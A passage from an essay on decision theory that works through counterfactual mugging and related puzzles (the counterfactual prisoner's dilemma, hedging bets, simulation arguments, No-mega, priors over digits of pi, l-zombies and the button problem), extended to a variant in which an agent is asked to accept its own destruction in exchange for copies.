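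This is not because a life is at stake. Another LessWrong writer described a related problem in which Omega flips a coin and, on one result, offers you $1. On the other result, it murders you if you would have taken the dollar. Anyone who wants to live would bind herself to refuse the dollar, however little she cares about copies. She would probably also bind herself to give up the hand, because the life it might save is her own. In the self-destruction variant, she would be risking her own life for a hundred others.

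For an agent with *c* at, say, 0.02, the argument is as strong as it is for $100, but the agent would find it harder to commit itself in advance. Nesov's contract sets a $1,000 penalty for refusing, which works because $1,000 is more than $100. A person facing destruction would refuse, pay the penalty and live. A fine would work only if she would rather die than pay it. Otherwise she would have to change how she makes decisions, and some agents never get a chance to do that beforehand.

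### Is the average circular?

Leong thought people should pay, but he considered most arguments for paying unsound. His main complaint was that they are circular. Their evidence that an agent should take counterfactual worlds into account is that agents who do so fare better on average, but that average includes the counterfactual worlds whose relevance is in dispute.

Appealing to success doesn't obviously help the case for paying. Yudkowsky defended one-boxing in Newcomb's problem by arguing that rational agents should win, and that they shouldn't cling to a particular ritual of thought if another wins more often. Leong pointed out that someone who refuses to pay can say the same thing. After tails, the refuser is $100 richer than the payer, and the payer seems to be the one clinging to a ritual.

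The first of the defender's two replies was that refusers argue in a circle too. If we judge each choice by its expected value once the agent is in the situation, EDT meets EDT's standard, CDT meets CDT's, and any other rule can meet its own in the same way. But a CDT or EDT agent will arrive at UDT if, before it is in the situation, it asks which way of deciding has the highest expected value by its estimate at that time.

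The other reply was about what decision theory is for. People who discuss counterfactual mugging haven't met Omega and want to know how to act if they ever do. For them the coin could still land either way, so they have every reason to include the heads branch in the average. Without that branch, the problem would only describe a stranger demanding $100 for no reason.

Leong didn't dispute that an agent benefits from committing in advance to pay in future muggings. But he saw no obvious reason why someone being mugged now, who had never thought about the problem, should reason as if she were planning ahead. Saying that decision theory is simply advice for one's future self seemed to him an attempt to prove the conclusion by definition. The defender's reply does seem to justify forming the plan, but their original disagreement was about whether someone who never formed the plan is justified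 in carrying it out.

Using the average is no more or less circular when the agent would lose her life instead of money. Readers of the 2010 comment are also thinking ahead, and may count both sides of the coin. But a reader with *c* below 0.01 who counts both sides will plan to refuse, so she can keep her life without rejecting the average.

Leong also considered a way round the dispute. Even a 1 in 50 chance that the case for refusing is mistaken would be enough, he said, to make paying the better bet. The figure is about right. Let *r* be the probability that the updateless calculation is the correct one. Paying then gains $4,950 with probability *r* and loses $100 otherwise, so it is worthwhile when *r* is above 100/5,050, or about 1 in 50. In the variant, the gain is 50*c* − 0.5 and the loss is 1. If *c* is above 0.01, the agent should accept when

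*r* > 1 / (50*c* + 0.5).

With *c* at 1, the agent again needs a credence of about 1 in 50 in the updateless calculation to justify paying. With *c* at 0.02, it needs a credence above two-thirds, and with *c* at 0.01 or below, even certainty isn't enough. The method assumes that we can weigh a gain under one theory against a loss under another, which is open to dispute. Leong thought the method was fine for someone who actually met Omega but didn't help in understanding what makes a decision right.

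### When Omega asks on either result

The argument that satisfied Leong, known as the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, does not rely on averages. He and another LessWrong user, cousin_it, came up with it independently in 2019. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 however it lands. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

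| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | gains $9,900 | gains $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | loses $100 | gains $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | gains $10,000 | loses $100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

Whatever the coin does, refusing saves the agent $100, and its answer can't change what it would have done on the other result. An agent that reasons this way always refuses and ends up with nothing, while an agent that always pays ends up $9,900 better off every time. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here the two players are the same agent on different sides of the coin. The refuser does worse in the world it is actually in, so the comparison doesn't require averaging over worlds that didn't happen. cousin_it couldn't think of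 an opposite case, in which an agent that ignores its counterfactual self is certain to get more.

One objection is that a purely self-interested agent could pay here without caring about any counterfactual world. It knows that it decides in much the same way after heads as after tails. If it pays, it can be confident that it would also have paid on the other result, and so that Omega is about to give it $10,000 in the real world. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem reasons the same way. In counterfactual mugging, however, the $10,000 never reaches the agent who pays, so this problem may not tell us much about counterfactual mugging.

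Leong at first answered that the two choices needn't match, since the agent sees heads in one case and tails in the other. His critic compared this to putting identical twins in rooms with differently coloured walls. The difference is real, but we should still expect the twins to act alike. Leong conceded the objection and proposed that Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that an agent could consistently pay in one case and not the other. This makes the choices less closely linked, but they are probably still linked, since most people who would pay $100 for $10,000 would also pay $200.

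Leong later published a harsher version, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains this, tells you how the coin landed and asks for $1. After you answer, Omega opens the envelope, and if it predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to you. Leong challenges the assumption that once an agent makes an observation, it stops caring about the worlds in which the observation went differently.

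One commenter said he would refuse, because his other self doesn't exist and so nobody gets punished. Someone replied that Omega would then correctly predict that he would refuse if the coin landed the other way, and would punish him in this case. Another commenter noted that Omega offers a bribe in the original version but makes a threat in the new one. Some people think an agent should respond to bribes and resist threats, because giving in to threats encourages more of them. Leong granted the point and stipulated that nobody will ever find out, that the agent can't deter Omega, and that Omega won't do it again. A third commenter wondered what the new version adds for defenders of CDT, who already know that they lose money to Omega. It probably adds little for someone who has accepted those losses.

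Neither version puts the agent's life at risk, but one that does is easy to build. Suppose that, however the coin lands, Omega asks the agent to accept destruction. Omega creates 100 unreachable copies of the agent if it predicts that the agent would have accepted had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Accept on both | destroyed, 100 copies: 100*c* | destroyed, 100 copies: 100*c* |
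| Accept on heads only | destroyed, no copies: 0 | survives, 100 copies: 1 + 100*c* |
| Accept on tails only | survives, 100 copies: 1 + 100*c* | destroyed, no copies: 0 |
| Refuse on both | survives alone: 1 | survives alone: 1 |

Agents who always accept are destroyed and leave a hundred copies in existence, whatever the coin does, while agents who always refuse survive alone. Always accepting is better when *c* is above 0.01. This is the same threshold as before, but comparing the two policies no longer involves probabilities or worlds that didn't happen.

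In the dollar version, the argument for paying applies to anyone who wants money, because payers and refusers want the same thing and payers always have more of it. In the destructive version, someone who wants to go on living and doesn't care about copies does better by refusing, whichever way the coin lands, so she can accept everything Leong says about counterfactual worlds and still refuse.

The example also doesn't settle the self-destruction variant for people who value copies. Suppose an agent values each copy at half its own life (*c* = 0.5). If it accepts in the example, it can be confident that a hundred copies will exist. It gives up a life worth 1 for copies worth 50, and might do so only because its two choices are closely linked. In the variant, the same agent would be accepting after tails, when no copies exist anywhere. Like the critic of the original dilemma, it could treat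 the two cases differently.

### Hedging with a side bet

cousin_it had another argument, which also aims to make the payer better off on both results. Suppose that before meeting Omega, each agent can place a bet at even odds on the coin that Omega will toss. An agent that plans to refuse bets *X* dollars on heads, so it finishes with *X* on heads and −*X* on tails. An agent that plans to pay bets *X* − 5,050 dollars on heads instead. (If that number is negative, it bets the corresponding amount on tails.) The payer finishes with

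- 10,000 + *X* − 5,050 = 4,950 + *X* on heads
- 5,050 − *X* − 100 = 4,950 − *X* on tails.

The payer ends up $4,950 ahead of the refuser whichever way the coin lands. In the simplest case, where *X* is 0, the payer bets $5,050 on tails. The refuser has no bet that guarantees finishing ahead of the payer. An even bet raises the result on one side of the coin by as much as it lowers the result on the other, so the payer's two results always sum to $9,900 and the refuser's to $0. However they bet, the payer must do better on at least one side.

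Leong objected that the agent isn't supposed to know about the offer beforehand, because if it did, it could simply commit to paying. An agent taken by surprise has no reason to have bet $5,050 on Omega's coin. The betting argument does show that an agent with a chance to prepare could spread the payer's average gain evenly across both sides of the coin.

Survival is harder to hedge, even with plenty of warning. An agent who accepts could bet $5,050 on tails and win, but Omega would destroy her before the money arrived. If she has children, the money might still matter to her in the way that life insurance does, compensating her family for losing her without giving her back her life. Unless she values what her heirs would receive more than her own survival, she is worse off on tails than if she had refused.

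A hedge could do for the variant what the side bet does for the standard problem only if it moved some of the reward from heads to tails in a form that the agent still values after its own destruction. Copies are the only such reward in the problem. If a third party could arrange for *k* fewer copies on heads and *k* more on tails, accepting would be worth 1 + (100 − *k*)*c* on heads and *kc* on tails, while refusing would be worth 1 on either side. The accepter is ahead on both when *k* is less than 100 and *kc* is greater than 1, and a suitable *k* exists only if *c* is above 0.01. With *c* at 0.02, for example, moving 75 copies gives the accepter 1.5 on each side. But nobody in the problem offers such a bet, and the agent couldn't hand over copies it can't reach.

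### The agent might be the simulation

The remaining argument is meant to show that a CDT agent can have a reason to pay even if it updates on the coin flip. If the coin lands heads, Omega needs to know what the agent would have done on tails. It might find out by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" therefore can't be sure the coin landed that way. It could be the simulation, in which case its answer causes Omega to pay the real agent $10,000 or to withhold it.

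Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far this idea can go. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that gives equal credence to being real and to being the predictor's simulation should take one box even by CDT, because doing so is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

They don't think the predictor has to run a literal simulation. If something is certain to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself, whatever it is made of.

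The same calculation for the standard problem gives Nesov's figure, 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Nesov counts the heads branch because it was once possible, whereas the CDT agent counts it because, as far as it knows, the coin may have landed heads. The CDT agent's argument rests on two awkward assumptions. It assumes that Omega, which never lies in Nesov's version, would let a simulation believe the coin landed tails when it had landed heads. It also assumes that the simulation wants the real agent to have the money, since the simulation won't spend any of it.

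The effect of the simulation's answer also matters. In an older LessWrong exchange about this argument, someone imagined a penniless friend, Bill, who creates a simulation of you whenever Omega's coin lands in your favor and has it hear a perfect imitation of Omega's request. If you hear the request, you might well be Bill's simulation. The person defending the simulation argument didn't see this as a reason to pay, because nothing Bill's simulation does would cause Omega to hand over money.

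A more serious objection in the same exchange concerned the number of simulations. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and gives only $100 on heads, but runs two simulations to make its prediction. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either simulation or the real agent, it has a 2/3 probability of being a simulation. Since 2/3 × $100 is greater than 1/3 × $101, it seems the agent should pay. Before the toss, though, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101, an average loss of 50 cents, so an agent that kept playing would lose money over time.

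The defender replied that this counts the reward twice, because if Omega runs two simulations, they can't each decide alone whether Omega pays. Cooper and colleagues formalize this reply. Their agent assigns credence to each position in proportion to how many instances of itself it expects there, and it also accounts for how much each instance affects the prediction. Suppose that Omega picks one of its two simulations at random and goes by its answer. Each simulation then determines the prediction only half the time, so the agent compares 2/3 × 1/2 × $100, or about $33.33, with 1/3 × $101, or about $33.67, and refuses. Adding more simulations makes the agent more likely to be one of them but correspondingly reduces each one's influence. Cooper and colleagues prove that the policies CDT allows don't depend on how many simulations one imagines, so long as the prediction depends on the agent's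 policy in the same way, and that these policies always include the one that is best as judged before the problem begins.

Under the theorem, CDT can allow worse policies as well as the best one. Suppose that Omega instead pays the $100 only if both simulations agree to pay. An agent that expects its other instances to pay will reason that, if it is a simulation, refusing would forfeit the $100, so it compares 2/3 × $100 with 1/3 × $101 and pays. An agent that expects them to refuse will refuse. Both policies are stable by CDT's standards, although paying loses an average of 50 cents a game. Cooper and colleagues find the same thing in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, where CDT allows a prisoner to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is best, but also allows her never to cooperate. Their results are also limited when a small change in the agent's policy can make the prediction jump.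 In some such cases, no reasonable view about where the agent might be makes CDT agree with the best policy.

In the self-destruction variant, suppose a CDT agent gives equal credence to being real and to being Omega's only simulation. If it is real and accepts, it loses a life worth 1. If it is the simulation, accepting creates a hundred copies, together worth 100*c*. Accepting is better when 0.5 × 100*c* > 0.5 × 1, so *c* must again be above 0.01. An agent that cares enough about copies can therefore accept without being updateless, provided it takes seriously the possibility that it is a simulation.

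Some agents who would pay $100 for this reason will refuse here. In the standard problem, a simulation that cares about the real agent has a reason to pay, because the real agent gets $10,000. In the variant, the real agent survives on heads whatever the simulation answers, and only the copies can gain. The simulation can't save itself, since it presumably stops running once Omega has its prediction. One participant in the older exchange said he wouldn't want to be thrown into the sun and then simulated down to the last atom, because continuity was important to his sense of self. If he also puts no value on copies, he has no reason to accept, since accepting would kill him if he is real and gain him nothing if he is the simulation.

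## From which earlier state of knowledge should the policy be chosen?

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best beforehand. In the calculations so far, "beforehand" has meant just before the toss, when heads had a probability of one half. But Nesov's agent had no chance to consider its policy then, because it hears about the game and the result together. Whoever works out its policy has to choose which of the agent's knowledge to set aside, and the recommendation can depend on that choice.

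Let *h* be the probability of heads in the chosen state of knowledge. In the self-destruction variant, accepting is worth *h*(1 + 100*c*) and refusing is worth 1, so accepting is better when

*c* > (1 − *h*) / (100*h*).

The threshold for *c* is 0.01 when *h* is one half. It rises to 0.09 when *h* is 1 in 10, and to 0.99 when *h* is 1 in 100, so the agent would then have to value a copy almost as much as itself. If *h* is 0, no value of *c* is high enough. The standard problem is just as sensitive to *h*. Paying there is worthwhile only if *h* is above 1/101, the same limit as in the variant when *c* is 1.

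### A coin older than the human race

In 2010 Benya Fallenstein, who wrote SUDT, considered an Omega that tossed its coin a million years ago and would have given the Earth a green sky on heads. Every human being has seen a blue sky all their life, and so has always had enough evidence to conclude that paying this Omega brings no benefit. Fallenstein thought at the time that the only reason to pay in counterfactual mugging was that an agent expecting the offer would rewrite itself to pay. Nobody under a blue sky has ever had an incentive to do that, so Fallenstein refused to pay.

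The age of the coin matters just as much in the self-destruction variant. If the policy is chosen using the odds of a million years ago, *h* is one half and the agent should accept if *c* is above 0.01. But given anything humans have ever known, *h* is 0 and the agent should refuse, however much it values copies. Asking what the agent would have wanted earlier in its life doesn't help, because it was never unsure about the sky.

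By 2014 Fallenstein had switched to favoring paying, for two reasons. First, if the sky were green, people with our blue-sky experiences would be l-zombies, mathematically possible minds that never physically exist, and Omega's prediction of their choice would still affect the real world. They would reason exactly as we do, so our certainty that the sky is blue can't be a good reason to refuse. Second, every way Fallenstein found to state updating as a general rule gave absurd advice in some problem where a choice affects whether the chooser exists. But if nobody was ever ignorant of the toss, the one half in the sum was never anyone's opinion, and the argument for paying can no longer be that the agent is being loyal to its earlier self.

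A later commenter tried to restore the ignorance. We know that the sky is blue, but we don't know what that implies until Omega explains the game, and a person could commit herself in advance not to update on such explanations. If she thought Omega equally likely to attach the reward to a blue sky or a green one, a commitment to pay would be worth $4,950 to her, as in Nesov's version. (The commenter's own example was closer to blackmail, where the same ignorance favours refusing.) The argument seems to answer the claim that nobody ever had an incentive to become a payer. But it works only for someone whose earlier self had thought about offers of this general type, and the result depends on which offers she expected.

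### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin toss with the parity of a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay on an even digit. Unlike a coin toss, the digit could not have come out differently, so the reward lies in a mathematically impossible branch.

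Nesov challenges the intuition that this makes a difference. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit knows no more about it than about an untossed coin. He suggests treating the digit's position as random, since Omega could have asked about the 10,001st digit, which is 5.

In the discussion that led to the post, one participant thought an agent should at least update on its own calculations. Suppose the agent can't calculate the digit now but will be able to later, and plans to refuse to pay if the digit is even. If it is even, the agent keeps its $100. If it is odd, Omega will simulate the agent, the simulation will calculate that the digit is odd and agree to pay, and the real agent will get $10,000. Updating on the calculation therefore seems to give the better outcome in both cases.

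Nesov replied that Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even, rather than what it will do on finding the true digit. To find out, Omega runs the agent's program but makes the check for whether the digit is odd return "no". The program then refuses, and the agent gets nothing.

A reader asked whether Nesov would also pay if the "coin" were the evenness of 0, and how Omega could compute a world in which 0 is odd. The same reader argued that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different, since the answer depends on how Omega is programmed. This problem doesn't arise if Omega asks only what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can run the agent on that announcement. Nesov thought it possible to replace the agent's knowledge of a digit of pi, because all of it comes from one procedure. Knowledge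 that 1 is odd would be harder to replace because it is spread much more widely through a mind, but he believed the idea extended to that case too.

Another version avoids the operation. Suppose nobody can yet learn anything about whether the 10¹⁰th digit of pi is odd, but everybody will be able to compute it later. Omega estimates now how likely the agent is to pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with that probability. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay $1. An agent sure to pay expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. An agent that will compute the digit and then do whatever benefits it most will refuse to pay when the digit is odd, so Omega, if it forecasts well, gives it nothing when the digit is even. An agent that updates on its own calculations therefore doesn't always get the reward in one case and avoid the payment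 in the other, even when Omega makes only an ordinary forecast.

But it is hard to say how much knowledge the agent should set aside when choosing its policy. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, another LessWrong post, imagines an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi and must write a program that can. Deciding whether the program should pay Omega is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi will take it. Consistency then seems to require that the program pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. A comment under the post makes Fallenstein's point about the sky for arithmetic, objecting that if Omega's "coin" were as simple as 1 = 1, the agent would have known the answer from the start and never committed to paying.

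An agent that accepts destruction over a digit of pi dies for the sake of copies that could have existed only if a contradiction were true. The formula does not account for this, so if the agent starts with *h* at one half, the threshold for *c* is still 0.01.

One of Nesov's readers noticed that with a mathematical coin, Omega could look up the digit first and ask only about even ones. Nesov stipulates that Omega isn't trying to win and runs the game whatever the digit is. Without that stipulation, an Omega with a list of even digits could destroy any number of agents who accept, without creating a single copy. The sum should therefore use the agent's probability that *this* digit is odd, given how Omega might have chosen it.

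### A predictor who rewards refusal

Even with an ordinary coin, an agent that sets aside the result still knows a lot, including that it is dealing with Omega and not with No-mega, the predictor who rewards agents that refuse to pay.

For the self-destruction variant, suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, and that No-mega creates 100 unreachable copies of anyone who would refuse to be destroyed.

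| Policy | If it meets Omega | If it meets No-mega |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.5 + 50*c* | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 + 100*c* |

Accepting is better when *c* is above 0.01 and

*p* < (50*c* − 0.5) / (150*c* − 0.5).

| Copy value, *c* | Accept if No-mega's probability is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 |
| 0.1 | 0.310 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0 |

At *c* = 1 the limit is 49.5/149.5, the same as in the standard problem. At *c* = 0.1 a hundred copies are worth ten lives, and the limit is 9/29, as the original commenter found for a prize ten times the price. No value of *c* raises the limit above one third, and the limit on No-mega is lower for an agent that cares only a little about copies.

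In 2020 the LessWrong user winwonce used this to argue that UDT might not recommend paying. Before the agent hears of any mugging, it has no obvious reason to think Omega likelier than No-mega. If each has a probability of one half, paying is worth 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475 and refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. Winwonce pointed out that meeting Omega doesn't settle the matter, because an agent entitled to use the discovery that Omega exists should be equally entitled to use the discovery that the coin landed tails, and then it shouldn't pay either.

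Nesov answered that this proves too much. Someone could also invent a predictor who pays $50,000 to people who *would* pay Omega, or one who rewards betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma, so thought experiments must exclude such characters to have answers. He said the standard answer uses a state of knowledge in which the agent knows the rules of the game but not the result of the toss, a state the agent is never actually in. He conceded that there is no deep reason to set aside knowledge of the toss but not of the rules, since UDT aims to set aside all knowledge. Setting aside only the toss makes the problem tractable.

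That seems an honest defence of the thought experiment, but it doesn't settle what someone who really met Omega should do. A reader asked about this in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* after learning that, under a broad prior, an agent pays because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. The reader was surprised that so many people said UDT pays without mentioning this condition.

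Some people have tried to show that muggers are more likely. One argument, from an earlier discussion, pairs every mind-reading agent with a "dual" that rewards whatever the first one punishes. If the two are equally probable, they cancel out. Omega supposedly avoids this because its dual would have to pose as Omega, and a liar is less likely once we assume that Omega is honest. The critic in that discussion doubted that the pairs match so neatly, and the definition of a dual had to change along the way.

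A reply to winwonce relied on simplicity instead. Under the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its probability. A full description of No-mega has to include Omega's game as well as No-mega's own behaviour, so if that takes 100 extra bits, No-mega is less likely by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Heads takes no longer to describe than tails, so its probability isn't reduced in this way. This is probably the best argument for ignoring No-mega, but it looks weaker for the self-destruction variant, because a being that rewards people who would never destroy themselves on request can be described without mentioning Omega.

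### How long to keep an old prior

Abram Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024) approaches the question with a repeated mugging, in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. A UDT agent keeps paying forever because the calculation is the same each time. Demski expects many readers who would happily pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth, and more so if a digit of pi replaces the coin. Some readers disagreed, and one compared the arrangement to a single mugging with a recurring payment.

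Demski came to prefer a second example, Lizard World. An agent starts with a 50% probability of finding itself among lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. It then lives its whole life on Earth, where it refuses every counterfactual mugging because the lizards would have rewarded that policy. Agents need broad priors to learn, but a broad prior will contain many such worlds, and a UDT agent keeps weighing them in its choices even after learning that it isn't in one.

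One remedy Demski considers is Eventual Learning, in which the agent applies UDT with a prior that lags behind its evidence. At time *t* it has updated on everything it observed up to an earlier time *f*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) increases without limit, so the agent eventually updates on every observation. Such an agent can pay Omega for a while, but must eventually stop. Demski doesn't insist on the rule. An imaginary opponent in the post objects that UDT departs from what is best in the actual branch only when it has a good reason, and Demski answers that a good reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good reason. Anyone who asks which prior to use with UDT is already looking for a standard for judging priors.

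The opponent also argues that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself so that it stops updating. Demski replies that he knows of no theorem showing that a UDT agent wouldn't want to rewrite itself too. He sketches some basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust*, but they wouldn't by themselves improve a bad prior.

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), written mainly about bargaining between superintelligent machines, treats the difficulty as a trade-off. Letting its actions depend on new information helps an agent respond well to surprises, while not doing so lets it cooperate with its counterfactual selves and keeps others from exploiting its reactions. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto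 agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide which actions should depend on which facts. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and no rule independent of the agent's beliefs determines which decision is right.

Another reader proposed that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has worked out. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the reader was willing to lose a few logical muggings in exchange. Soto doubted that anyone can sharply separate what an agent calculates from what it observes. He worried more that other agents would ignore the distinction and gain by committing themselves before they had thought things through. The reader wasn't persuaded that this was a problem for someone who respected the distinction. The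 proposal is at least a clear rule for facing Omega, though the $4.50 example shows what an agent gives up by following it.

### When the mistake is fatal

A prior can leave out something important. In *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto grants that an agent can include this worry in its prior, but adds that "eventually your prior needs to end", and that this happens well before the agent knows enough to commit itself permanently. A policy of accepting one's own destruction is among the most permanent commitments an agent can make.

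In a single offer, the permanence of the agent's destruction doesn't alone change the calculation, because the loss of 1 already includes the agent's whole future. Suppose that an agent with *c* at 0.05 thinks *h* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0. Its average *h* is 0.25, so accepting is worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. Refusing is worth 1, so it should accept. If it could first learn the value of *h*, it would accept only if *h* were 0.5, and that plan is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The agent therefore has good reason to wait, but Omega wants an answer now. The comparison would be the same for a payment of money with the same ratio of reward to loss.

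The difference appears when the agent has a future in which to correct its prior. Soto suggests that agents who keep updating might outlast those who bet everything on an early prior, much as gamblers who stake only part of their money outlast those who always maximise their expected wealth. He allows that agents who update might instead lose most of their resources to others who exploit them. Accepters certainly don't survive as long in the self-destruction variant, but survival isn't the goal of an agent with a high *c*.

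Demski also considers a compromise in which the agent on heads bargains with the agent on tails. If Omega will call five times about one toss, and the agent starts with $500, paying twice maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, leaving it with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails. An agent that can be destroyed only once can't accept two calls out of five, but it could accept with some probability *r*, and Omega could create the copies with the same probability. The product is then (1 − *r*)(1 + 100*rc*), which is largest at *r* = 0.5 − 1/(200*c*) if *c* is above 0.01. An agent with *c* at 1 would accept 49.5% of the time, and one with *c* at 0.02 would accept 25% of the time. The compromise spares about half of the agents that would otherwise have accepted, but the rest are still destroyed.

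Eventual Learning protects an agent even less, because it allows the oldest prior to govern the earliest choices. With $100 at stake, an agent can afford to pay for some weeks before the evidence corrects its prior. When paying destroys the agent, a bad prior can lead it to accept destruction before that evidence arrives. Demski mentions that theories of learning often have to assume a world without deadly traps, since an agent can't learn from a mistake that kills it.

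## What if the choice affects whether the chooser ever exists?

Fallenstein's idea of l-zombies, possible minds that never physically exist, gives an agent reason to doubt that it exists in a world where the coin landed tails, even when it hears Omega announce tails. That knowledge would otherwise seem safe to keep when choosing a policy, however much else the agent sets aside.

### The choices of people who don't exist

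An l-zombie (the "l" stands for "logical") is a computer program that would reproduce all of a person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anyone ran it, but nobody ever does. The idea assumes that a mind needs a physical process to have experiences. (The philosophers' zombie, by contrast, has a living body and a working brain but no experiences.) Fallenstein doubted that there are any l-zombies, because in an infinite universe every possible brain probably turns up somewhere. But nobody can be certain of that, and the idea helps in working out what a person may conclude from her own existence.

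If she can't conclude from having experiences that she exists, she should think she is almost certainly an l-zombie, because in a universe of limited size most possible minds never physically exist. Fallenstein was unwilling to accept this. Suppose instead that everyone reasons, "I have experiences, so I exist." L-zombies would also reason this way and be wrong, but only people who exist would experience the thought, and they would be right. The habit seems harmless as long as nothing depends on what l-zombies decide.

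In one of Fallenstein's examples, Omega tosses a biased coin. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, it lets you choose between a splendid future for humanity and humanity's destruction. Otherwise, it predicts which you would have chosen and brings about the opposite. If you hear the offer and update on it, you will pick the splendid future. But if you are someone who would pick it, humanity has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, compared with 999 in 1,000 if you would pick destruction. When the coin lands on the common result, nobody hears the offer, so the version of you that hears it is an l-zombie, but its answer still determines what happens to everybody.

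Fallenstein thought you should choose destruction and be deeply sad about it. Feeling cheerful about having probably saved humanity would do no good, because the only person who could feel that way is in the world about to end.

The self-destruction variant has much the same structure. If the coin lands heads, the agent is alive, but nobody hears Omega announce tails. Whether a hundred copies exist still depends on what the agent would have said if it had heard that announcement.

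Several readers doubted that Omega could make such a prediction without running the agent. One compared Omega to a man who insists he has no JavaScript interpreter, only a program that works out what any piece of JavaScript would output. Fallenstein replied that Omega could make the prediction from much less, such as the person's comments on LessWrong. It may not matter who is right. If Omega runs the agent, the agent might be the simulation, which can give even a CDT agent a reason to accept. Otherwise, the argument about l-zombies applies.

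Another reader objected that an l-zombie never thinks anything, so it can't be wrong in thinking that it exists. That seems correct, but the argument doesn't need the l-zombie to have a mistaken belief. A program has a definite output for each input even if nobody runs it, much as pi has a googolth digit that nobody has calculated, and Omega's prediction depends on that output.

### The button problem

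The button problem is Fallenstein's example of the absurd advice that updating can give. Suppose that Omega kidnapped you in 2014, put you into suspended animation, and has just woken you in the year 2100. It gives you a box with a red button. Pressing the button does you a small harm and has no other effect. (Fallenstein originally used torture, then agreed after a reader's complaint that losing $1 would have made the point just as well.) Omega explains that it hands over the button in only two cases:

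- humanity has survived and flourished, and Omega predicted that you would press
- humanity has died out, and Omega predicted that you wouldn't.

In any other case, Omega would have woken you without giving you the button.

Let the harm have a utility of −1, humanity's survival a utility of *V*, and its extinction a utility of 0. Survival and extinction each have a prior probability of one half, and Omega predicts wrongly with a small probability ε, which gives four possible worlds.

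| World | Prior | Policy of pressing | Policy of not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, Omega right | (1 − ε)/2 | button, worth *V* − 1 | no button, worth *V* |
| Survival, Omega wrong | ε/2 | no button, worth *V* | button, worth *V* |
| Extinction, Omega right | (1 − ε)/2 | no button, worth 0 | button, worth 0 |
| Extinction, Omega wrong | ε/2 | button, worth −1 | no button, worth 0 |

SUDT, which picks the policy that is best under the prior, uses all four rows. Pressing is worth *V*/2 − 1/2 and not pressing is worth *V*/2, so the agent doesn't press. Its policy affects only when Omega hands over the button and whether the agent gets hurt, not whether humanity survived.

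Naive updating, as Fallenstein calls it, keeps only the worlds in which the agent has the button and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The difficulty is that each policy leaves a different pair of worlds. For an agent that presses, having the button means that humanity survived with probability 1 − ε, so pressing is worth

(1 − ε)(*V* − 1) + ε(−1) = (1 − ε)*V* − 1.

If an agent with the button doesn't press it, the probability that humanity survived is only ε, so not pressing is worth ε*V*. Pressing is better whenever *V* is above 1/(1 − 2ε), which is barely more than 1 if Omega is reliable. The agent hurts itself to "make" humanity have survived.

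A more careful version, which Fallenstein calls pseudo-Bayesian decision theory and which we can call pseudo-updating, rules out no worlds. It keeps the prior probabilities and gives a utility of zero to every world in which the chooser doesn't exist, meaning here that nobody has the experience of holding the button. The idea is that updating might really be indifference to what happens in such worlds. Pressing is now worth

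(1 − ε)/2 × (*V* − 1) + ε/2 × (−1) = ½[(1 − ε)*V* − 1],

and not pressing is worth ½ε*V*. Both numbers are exactly half of what naive updating gives. An agent has the button with probability one half whichever policy it follows, so naive updating divides both values by the same number, and their order can't change.

With ε at 0.01 and *V* at a million, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Press | Don't press | Recommendation |
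|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 989,999 | 10,000 | press |
| Pseudo-updating | 494,999.5 | 5,000 | press |
| SUDT | 499,999.5 | 500,000 | don't press |

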